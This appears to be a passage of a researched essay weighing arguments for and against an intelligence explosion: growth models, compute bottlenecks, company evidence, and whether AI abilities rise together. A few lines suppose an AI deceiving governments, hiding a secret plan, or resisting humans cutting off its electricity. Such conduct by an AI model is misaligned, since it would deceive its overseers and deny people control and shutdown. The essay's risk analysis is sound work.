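Resistance is the effort it takes to raise a system's intelligence by one unit. Once an AI does most of the design work on itself, the effort put into improving it rises with its intelligence. If resistance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. Bostrom also considers a case in which resistance falls as intelligence rises. In that case, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months and reaches infinity after 18 months.

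The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) relies on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, and each machine builds one 10% more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth machine will be about 117 times as intelligent as the original designers.

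In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treats whether self-improving AI would keep accelerating as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability is gained by using thinking ability to build better minds. The process resembles a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to 0.9 more of the same size, the series dies out after a total of ten, but if each leads to 1.1 more, the series keeps growing. One of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting good returns is that natural selection did not need more and more time for each step from ape brains to human ones. This is some evidence about brains, but little evidence about how hard it is to improve software that thousands of people are already working on.

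### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that proponents have mostly assumed the growth they need. The target is the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, which requires rapid growth to continue through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

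1. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and growth this fast seldom lasts. A well-known model from 1960 implied that the world's population would be infinite by 2026. It is now 2026, and there are a little over 8 billion people.
2. Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (after inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one.
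3. A single bottleneck is enough to slow everything down. If you can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but not the last tenth, the whole process gets only ten times faster.
4. Physical constraints get in the way. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the things that produce it. Exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 millionfold in 50 years, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent.

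Thorstad then argues that the proponents' evidence is too weak to overcome these doubts. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with one example. Alan Turing was supposedly only a little better at design than the average person, yet his designs led to the computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad points out that this is a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that growth would continue through many generations. The example also concerns skill at design, which isn't the same as intelligence. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent but couldn't have designed a computer.

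Bostrom gives more detail, but much of it doesn't strengthen the argument. Training an AI on the whole Library of Congress would probably improve the AI, but humanity already has the Library of Congress and isn't superintelligent. Bostrom also offers no evidence that one clever insight in software would produce superintelligence, though perhaps it could.

Bostrom argues that resistance to improvement falls as systems improve, supposing that computers have doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, since the research needed to keep up Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip capacity, rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Intelligence also did not double each time the number of transistors did. Thorstad concludes that resistance has been rising.

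Some of these objections are much better than others. The fifth depends on the choice of scale. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that chess ratings are logarithmic. A program that gains 50 points every year improves linearly in rating, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a third every year. Neither scale is obviously the right one. Thorstad can still fairly ask proponents to name a scale on which intelligence grows explosively and this growth would matter.

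Ideas get harder to find in almost every field that economists have studied, but whether this would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how fast they get harder to find compared with how fast AI gets better at finding them.

### When doublings speed up

Let A be the quality of an AI system, and suppose that it improves at a rate that depends on how good it already is:

dA/dt = A^r

The left side is the increase in A per unit of time. Everything depends on the exponent r. If A starts at 1, these are the times that successive doublings take, in arbitrary units:

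| r | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 1 to 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 62 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.94 |

With r at 0.5, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last. With r at 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. With r at 1.5, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would take exactly 2 units of time in total. Some forecasters of a singularity have this kind of growth, called hyperbolic, in mind.

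Even when r is 0.5, the system keeps improving without limit, though more and more slowly. The AIs in Naam's model, by contrast, approach a fixed limit.

Economists usually derive r from a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord explains how to adapt it to AI. Here A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much work it can do with a given amount of computing. It improves according to

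dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating work and getting in one another's way. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.74 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls by about 29% each time A doubles.

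As long as people do the research and their number stays fixed, r is 1 − β. Any positive β then makes growth slower than exponential, as Thorstad expects. But suppose that AI can do the research as well as people can. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. So L = C × A, where C is the amount of computing. Putting this into the equation gives

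dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With computing held constant, r = 1 + λ − β. The 1 stands for steady exponential growth, λ for the boost from the extra AI researchers, and β for the slowdown as ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2, so growth accelerates even though extra researchers bring diminishing returns and ideas get harder to find.

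Thorstad's own example, Moore's law, illustrates this. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies chip capacity by about three million, while research effort rose only 18-fold. For growth to have stayed steady, 18^λ must equal 3,000,000^β, so β is only about a fifth of λ. If λ is 1, r is about 1.8. This means that if the researchers had been AIs whose numbers rose in proportion to chip capacity, their numbers would have grown far faster than the difficulty of the work, and progress would have accelerated.

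Thorstad is right that each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took more effort than the last. But Bostrom defines resistance as effort per unit of improvement, not per doubling. By that definition, resistance fell more than 100,000-fold, because later doublings added far more transistors. The history of Moore's law is therefore poor evidence against an intelligence explosion. That doesn't make Bostrom's whole argument sound, because transistor counts don't measure intelligence, and any number of researchers would still need factories to make chips.

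### Weak and strong versions

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, replied to Thorstad and other critics in 2025. They distinguish a strong singularity hypothesis, which requires the kind of growth that Thorstad doubts, from a weak one that requires much less. They argue that the weak version has better arguments for it, faces less serious objections, and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, an abstract for a talk, similarly treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but rapid changes that matter for safety as a credible result of self-improvement.

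This is a good reply to someone who thinks Thorstad refuted the risk arguments in general. If AI became much better than people at research and hacking within a year and then stopped improving, its growth would not have been infinite, and perhaps not even by orders of magnitude, but a great deal might already have gone wrong. It is a weak reply to Thorstad, who says only that arguments without the singularity hypothesis need extra work. Thorstad's reasons are much the same as those Grace gives about AI with a modest advantage.

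Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend strong growth using estimates of λ/β for several kinds of software. Growth accelerates if this ratio is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β. A reader who checked the draft found that one 90% interval should have started at 0.82, not 0.082, and Kirk-Giannini agreed. He also changed an estimate of 1.58 to 1.66, because the first came from a more complicated statistical method than he had meant to use. The reader had also questioned the estimate of 1.51 for linear programming, where the more complicated method gives 1.077.

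None of these corrections moves an estimate from one side of 1 to the other. But for linear programming, one method implies clear acceleration and another implies almost none. Even the corrected interval, from 0.82 to 2.42, is consistent with the process either slowing down or speeding up dramatically.

The same reader's more fundamental objection was that running two copies of an AI isn't like hiring two researchers, because different people bring different ideas and training, while identical copies would share every blind spot. Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of a talented engineer called Ava. If a laboratory could duplicate Ava, the copies could retrain and come up with new ideas of their own, while each extra person it hired would probably be less good than the last. The reader accepted that a few Avas would be nearly as useful as the example suggests, but expected thousands of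 them to suffer from groupthink.

The equation can represent this disagreement by letting useful research labour grow only as A^γ, where γ is less than 1. Then r = 1 + γλ − β. If λ/β is 1.4, growth accelerates only if γ is above about 0.7. So growth can accelerate even if the copies are somewhat less useful than new people, but not if they are much less useful.

### How fast the feedback might be

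*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates how quickly progress might accelerate if AI took over all of AI research. Its co-authors include the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The paper uses estimates from three areas of AI research, where r, the ratio of λ to β, is between 1.2 and 1.9. On average λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is 1.39.

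Software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. If each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, then after nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, although λ was meant to allow for researchers getting in one another's way. Computing grew rapidly over the same period, and some of the progress attributed to researchers probably came from that growth. Chan and colleagues warn that this could bias the results upwards.

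If λ is instead 1 and the ratio of λ to β stays the same, β is about 0.72 and r about 1.28. The tenfold acceleration then takes about 12 doublings and 23 months, instead of nine doublings and 17 months. A six-month delay is too short to be reassuring. The forecast has a bigger problem, which is that the ratio itself may be wrong. For two of the three areas, the 90% interval includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

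The derivation also treats better software as a way to run more AI researchers, not better ones. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and notes that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) partly addresses this by separating efficiency, which lets the same chips do more research, from capability, which reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. The difference matters because of Thorstad's bottlenecks. If people must do a tenth of the work, adding AI researchers can make research at most ten times faster. If more capable AI reduces that share to a hundredth, the limit rises to a hundred times.

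### Why growth would not head to infinity

If you run Chan and colleagues' equation for another two months, A becomes infinite. They don't think this would happen, and note that progress must eventually reach computational and physical limits. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field thinks it would. So it would be a mistake to take these equations to mean that optimisation power grows without limit. People use them because they might fit much of the rise before it ends.

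Ord also argues that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. For example, if dA/dt = A × log(A), the logarithm of A grows exponentially. Each doubling takes less time than the last, but infinitely many doublings would still take an infinite amount of time. Similarly, if A grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would still be finite at every future date.

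Ord argues that this is the normal case and doesn't depend on choosing an unusual equation, because the equations wrongly assume that improvements feed back instantly. An AI has to design a successor, train it and put it to work before the successor can improve anything. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum, however short, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A remains finite however large the improvements are.

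In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a simple model in which computer speeds double in two years, AI researchers running on the faster computers manage the next doubling in one year, the next takes six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point speed is infinite. But if no doubling can take less than three months, because someone has to build the chips, speed never becomes infinite. The first four doublings still take three years and nine months. After that, speed doubles every three months, which is exponential growth and still very fast, at 16-fold a year.

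For self-improvement to reach infinity in a finite time, the generation time must fall towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Halving it every time is enough, but reducing it to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its original length isn't, because the sum of those fractions grows without limit. Even a fixed improvement per generation will reach infinity if the generation time falls quickly enough, but no improvement per generation is large enough if it doesn't.

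An AI can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but the gains would probably soon run out without changes to the model itself. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If progress became ten times as fast as today, Chan and colleagues' A would be doubling about every two weeks. To sustain that pace with a three-month training run in every round of improvement, A would have to increase about a hundredfold per round. Chan and colleagues mention ways round this, such as improving a model repeatedly after its main training or making the training itself more efficient, but say that nobody knows how far these can go.

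Ord thinks an explosion with a minimum generation time might go through several phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially at roughly today's pace. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate. Finally, growth slows as the system approaches a ceiling.

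That ceiling could be well below any limit on intelligence. Silicon chips may be far less powerful than the best possible computers, and neural networks may be far from the best possible algorithms. There may not be enough data to teach an AI some skills, especially where nothing can check its answers automatically. Or the first AI to improve itself may have a weakness that its successors inherit. Ord therefore suggests different intelligence explosions might stop at different levels, and criticises people who assume any explosion would end in something like perfect rationality.

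This is a problem for arguments that go straight from self-improvement to an AI that can do almost anything. It is much less of a problem for those who think AI needs only a sufficient advantage over people, since growth might level off above that point as easily as below it. Ord doesn't find slower growth reassuring either, because if self-improvement made AI research ten times faster and then stopped accelerating it, there would still be a decade of progress every year.

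A measure of AI can even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, if an AI becomes perfectly reliable at some kind of task, the average time it works on that task before making a mistake is infinite, but the AI may be no better at anything else. Other measures avoid this problem, but Ord warns that no measurement over a limited period can prove that growth will or won't go to infinity, because that depends on the whole curve.

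### Whether computing would run out

So far, more AI researchers have always meant more research. But AI researchers need a lot of computing power to test their ideas. If computing power is scarce, a million brilliant researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of computing and one of research labour, and both matter equally. If σ is 2, a hundredfold increase in labour raises the laboratory's effective research effort about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, the same increase raises it less than twofold, and even infinite labour could only double it.

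In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that the conditions for an explosion depend on σ. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that λ be larger than β, as before. If σ is below 1, compute eventually limits progress, and an explosion requires that ideas get easier to find as research advances. They find that implausible, since human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

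Whitfill and Wu try to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If the companies bought much more computing per researcher as computing became cheaper relative to researchers' wages, that suggests one can replace the other. Their first calculation counts raw computing and gives a σ of 2.58, which implies there is no bottleneck. Their second counts the number of experiments near the size of the largest models and gives −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

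The two methods give different results because calculations got cheaper relative to wages while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. The price of a calculation fell steeply, and companies moved so much of their spending to computing that it seems to have replaced labour. Experiments got more expensive because the largest models grew even faster than calculations got cheaper. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing anyway, as you would expect if they couldn't do without the experiments.

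Neither number is very reliable. Both are based on only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second method, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a different estimate, that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Even the first method gives a different result when Whitfill and Wu change how they calculate the price of computing. σ is then 0.89, just on the side where computing is a bottleneck.

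The main disagreement is about how well small experiments predict results in large models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is a reliable guide, a laboratory can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-sized test, and skilled researchers can save computing power by choosing the tests well. This would help most if AI kept getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests, since a fixed saving only delays the point at which computing power limits progress. Chan and colleagues think such improvement is plausible and say more data is needed.

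*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that self-improving AI would keep accelerating. Its experiments suggest that improvements which work equally well at every size account for only a small part of past gains in efficiency. Many of the other improvements may need ever more computing power to produce gains. If so, part of what looks like progress in software comes from having bigger computers, and it would slow if the supply of computers stopped growing.

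The supply of chips probably won't stop growing, though. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in their model. A feedback loop through revenue, factories and power stations could keep AI progress accelerating even if software improvements alone could not, but it would be slower than a loop that runs entirely on existing chips. It would also give governments and electricity companies a chance to interfere.

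Cunningham and colleagues also explain how progress could speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process ends up needing no computing at all, overall efficiency only doubles. Similarly, if AI works on code that already runs at half the maximum possible efficiency, it can at most double that efficiency. A company that measured its progress while it was speeding up might think an intelligence explosion had begun.

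### What AI companies have seen so far

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. That figure seems to be rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The estimate relies on AI engineers' reports of their own productivity, and people sometimes misjudge how much a tool helps them.

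AI systems already do much of the work in AI companies. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

AI models have been worse at coming up with new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI tested whether leading models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one method, and an AI might do better at matching another. But if finding new methods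 is the part of research that AI can't yet do, it is the sort of bottleneck that Thorstad describes.

Better evidence exists, but much of it is secret. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Even the people who saw this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

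In October 2026, as Decrypt reported, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing and organisational investment.

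In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that AI agents already control some of the computing used to develop the next Gemini models.

Perhaps things changed in the weeks between the two statements, or perhaps people choose their words less carefully in interviews than in written reports. But both statements could also be true at the same time. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs more research effort each year to keep its index rising at the same rate. AI could supply much of that extra effort, and so be a major factor in the gains, without speeding them up. An intelligence explosion would require AI's contribution to grow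 faster than the difficulty of the research, and the steady rise of Google DeepMind's index is evidence that, up to October, it had not.

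## Whether ability rises together across domains

Google DeepMind's internal index and the Epoch Capabilities Index both reduce an AI system's ability to one number. Most arguments about intelligence explosions do the same, and Genewein and colleagues describe AI as moving along a "continuum of machine intelligence". Some critics don't think there is a single quantity to measure. If they are right, an AI could get better at some tasks, perhaps at the expense of others, but there would be no general ability whose growth improved every skill.

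### Intelligence as a set of trade-offs

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He also argued that no mind can be good at everything, and compared a general-purpose AI to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs passably and none very well.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed this argument the same year in an essay now on his blog, The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel objects to a diagram in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that puts mice, Einstein and superhuman AI on a single line. He thinks intelligence is more like biological fitness, which always depends on the environment. An organism fitter than every existing species in that species' own habitat would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade and hunt better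 than a pack of orcas. Nobody could build such an organism, because features that help in one place usually hurt in another. Hoel thinks superintelligence is impossible for the same reason, and he expects specialists to outcompete generalists.

But a dangerous AI would not have to beat every specialist at its own speciality. Orcas swim much better than people, yet people keep orcas in tanks. Kelly's point about the word "smarter" has a similar problem, because even without a single scale of intelligence, one side can be more capable than another if it is better at everything that matters in a particular conflict.

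Hoel also cites the "no free lunch" theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready, who proved that if an algorithm does better than average on one class of problems, it must do worse on the rest. Suppose there are ten closed boxes, each of which may or may not contain a coin, and you want to find a coin by opening as few boxes as possible. If all 1,024 possible arrangements are equally likely, even the cleverest strategy takes as many tries on average as opening the boxes from left to right. You learn nothing about the next box from those you have opened, because for every arrangement in which it contains a coin, there is another that differs only in that box being empty.

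This depends entirely on counting all arrangements equally. If the coins are usually near the right-hand end, a searcher who notices this and starts there will beat one who doesn't. The real world has a great deal of this kind of structure. Ordinary software can shrink an English novel to less than half its size, whereas fewer than one in a thousand long strings of bits has a description even 11 bits shorter than the string itself. Like most such strings, nearly all the problems in the theorem's average are patternless, so nobody could learn anything from them. The Legg-Hutter score avoids this problem by giving more weight to simple environments.

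Hoel accepts that the theorem averages over possible worlds regardless of how likely they are, and he doesn't rest his case on it. He treats it as one example of a broader principle that improving a mind in one way makes it worse in another. A reader replied that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems despite this principle. The reader argued that every gain may eventually require a loss elsewhere, but that people could be far from that point. The reader compared this to speed, which is limited by the speed of light, though many machines go much faster than people without getting anywhere near that limit.

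I think this reply is right, and events since 2017 support it. Part of Hoel's evidence was that neural networks which had learned one task usually did badly when researchers tried them on a different one. A single language model can now write poems, software and mathematical proofs. In a later note, Hoel acknowledges that individual systems do very well across many tasks. He expects AI as general as people within his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

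### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis had much the same argument in December 2025. LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his view, people are highly specialised and think of themselves as general only because they can't imagine the problems they can't solve. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said that the brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

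LeCun supported his view with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible signals, and the number of ways to sort them into two groups is 2 to the power of that number. Describing all the connections in a brain might take about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits, so there can be at most 2^(3 × 10¹⁵) different brains, which is a vanishingly small fraction of the number of ways to sort the signals.

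The arithmetic is correct, but nearly all those ways of sorting signals are patternless and useless, which is the same weakness the no-free-lunch theorem has. Hassabis's argument has a different weakness, which LeCun pointed out. A person with unlimited paper can carry out any computation, but most would take so long that the ability is worthless in practice. LeCun also said the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, because he objects to calling human-level intelligence "general". Neither view is very reassuring to someone worried about AI. If people are as specialised as LeCun thinks, machines should be able to far outperform them at many tasks.

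### Limits that come from biology

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and Hoel, argues that many of the trade-offs in human minds come from having a body. A bigger brain uses more energy, produces more heat and has to fit through the birth canal. Smaller, more tightly packed neurons seem to help with processing complex information, but human neurons are already close to the size at which random misfiring would cause serious trouble. Evolution also selected for reproduction in social groups, where being likeable could be more useful than being right. None of these constraints applies to a data centre, which can have its own power station.

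According to the essay, human skills may also trade off against each other less than Hoel supposes. People who are good at one kind of mental test tend to be good at others. Where two ways of thinking do conflict, an AI might be able to switch one off for a while, which people can rarely do.

This shows that machines don't have to share our limits. They may still have their own. A company that uses computing power to teach a model to program can't use that same power to teach it to see. But an AI doesn't need every skill in the same neural network, because a model that plays chess badly can run a chess program, as people do. So specialists may well beat generalists at each task, as Hoel expects, but that wouldn't protect anyone from a generalist that can use them.

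### Intelligence as efficient learning

According to Ord, François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC series of puzzle tests, defines intelligence as the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently. Chollet thinks adding up skills is the wrong way to measure it. His definition measures capability per unit of input, where the inputs include training data, built-in knowledge and computing. A program that reached a given standard at chess after ten games would be more intelligent than one that needed ten million. By this definition, AI companies could raise their models' scores in every field by spending more on each, without making the models any more intelligent.

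The latest of the tests, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. Harvey's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (2026) reports that when the test came out in March 2026, people scored 100% and the leading models scored under 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) adds that Astra used fewer actions than the median person.

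That is a remarkable improvement in six months in the ability that Chollet says matters most. It doesn't quite meet his definition, because Astra's training used far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Astra also seems unable to build on what it learns. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that the model invents its own notation to keep track of a new environment, but doesn't carry it over to the next task.

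An AI that learns inefficiently can still be dangerous if it has learned enough. Efficient learning would matter most in situations with no training data, such as a conflict between AI and humanity. There are many records of wars between countries, but none of an AI trying to stop several governments from cutting off its electricity.

### A common factor in test scores

If skills really did trade off, models that did well on one test should tend to do badly on others. Researchers can check this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on the same scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index uses their method. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

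score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best match the real scores.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and test, but these were enough to link the tests. If model A beats model B on an easy test, and model C beats A on a hard one, the method can compare B with C even if they never took the same test.

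One number per model predicts the scores surprisingly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reaches a similar conclusion using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation. That sum captures about half of the variation, and all its weights are positive, so models that are good at one test tend to be good at the others.

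The next-best sum, which was only borderline significant, gave high scores to models that were good at working as agents but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised this pattern as typical of Anthropic's Claude models, which is why it was called "Claudiness". Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that recent Claude models were still better at software than their general level would suggest, though their shortfall in mathematics might be shrinking.

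So there is little sign of a strong trade-off, but the common factor may be less meaningful than it looks. Among children aged two to twelve, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. The release dates of AI models have a similar effect on correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on two benchmarks, with 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds and 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind. But a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test, which raises all three figures.

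Epoch AI considers two explanations for the common factor. One underlying ability might make a model better at everything, or many separate abilities might improve together because customers want them all and companies work on them all. Test scores would look much the same in either case. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for many separate abilities, and thinks the large sums companies spend on specialised training data may be stronger evidence.

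Whether abilities rise together matters for risk arguments because many of the skills that would help an AI overpower humanity are not sold as products. If there is one underlying ability, an AI that is brilliant at mathematics and programming will probably also be good at military strategy or deceiving governments. If the abilities are separate, it may be poor at these skills until someone trains it on them.

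The common factor also says little about how AI compares with people. Most people solve nearly all of the abstract puzzles in the earlier ARC tests and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models do the reverse, and no single scale can represent both. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab therefore gave each model and each group of people four abilities instead of one, in *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). This predicted scores that it hadn't seen much better than a single index did. By the end of August 2026, it placed the best models as follows:

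| Ability | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every group, including committees of experts |
| Long tasks as an agent | About level with skilled generalists |
| Abstract puzzles | Above the average person, below experts |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, as no leading model has taken them |

These placements are rough. The lab had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations, and people's placement differed in four of its ten runs, with the average person still ahead of the models at abstract puzzles. Combining scientific knowledge and reasoning into one category probably also overstates AI's ability, because many of the tests reward remembering facts from across a field rather than being able to do research in it.

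Any index also has a problem with its units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch's index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The index can show that one model is better overall than another, but "twice as good" has no clear meaning.

### Task length in different fields

METR measures an AI model by its "time horizon", the time a human expert needs for tasks at which the model has a 50% success rate. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons in other fields from published benchmark scores. In early 2025 the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in programming, mathematics contests and science questions, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer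 through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing about as fast. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software was growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

Differences in growth rate matter more in the long run than differences in level. Closing a fiftyfold gap takes about 5.6 doublings, so a weaker skill that doubles every four months reaches the stronger one's present level in just under two years, while one that doubles every 20 months takes more than nine. Computer use seems to have been late rather than slow to improve. On WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, AI agents' success rate rose from 15% in 2023 to 74.3% in early 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*.

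METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but AI was already fairly good in most of the fields it examined. Benchmarks are usually cheap to run and mark, which makes them easier to train for than real work. They hardly cover management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

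A horizon also depends on how often the AI has to succeed. According to Huxiu, GPT-6 Astra can work alone on 12-hour tasks if a 50% success rate is enough, but only on 70-minute tasks if the rate must be 80%. The 80% figure, or one for an even higher success rate, is more relevant to an AI with a secret plan that one visible mistake would ruin.

Even an infinite time horizon would not mean unlimited intelligence. Ord's point that the average time between mistakes can go to infinity applies here too. If an AI gets each step of a task right with probability p, it makes a mistake every 1/(1 − p) steps on average. That is every 100 steps at 99% reliability, every 1,000 at 99.9%, and every 10,000 at 99.99%, so the average grows a hundredfold while reliability rises by less than one percentage point.

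An AI with an infinite METR time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR tests. Ord notes that it might still be unable to keep learning, learn from a few examples, or be creative, since METR doesn't test for these. Another AI could still be better at the tested skills by solving harder problems or using less computing power.

### Ten abilities, from 0 to 10

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, try to measure all the main mental abilities separately. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. From a standard theory of human intelligence, they take ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, and test AI models with tasks like those psychologists give to people. They scored two OpenAI models:

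| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
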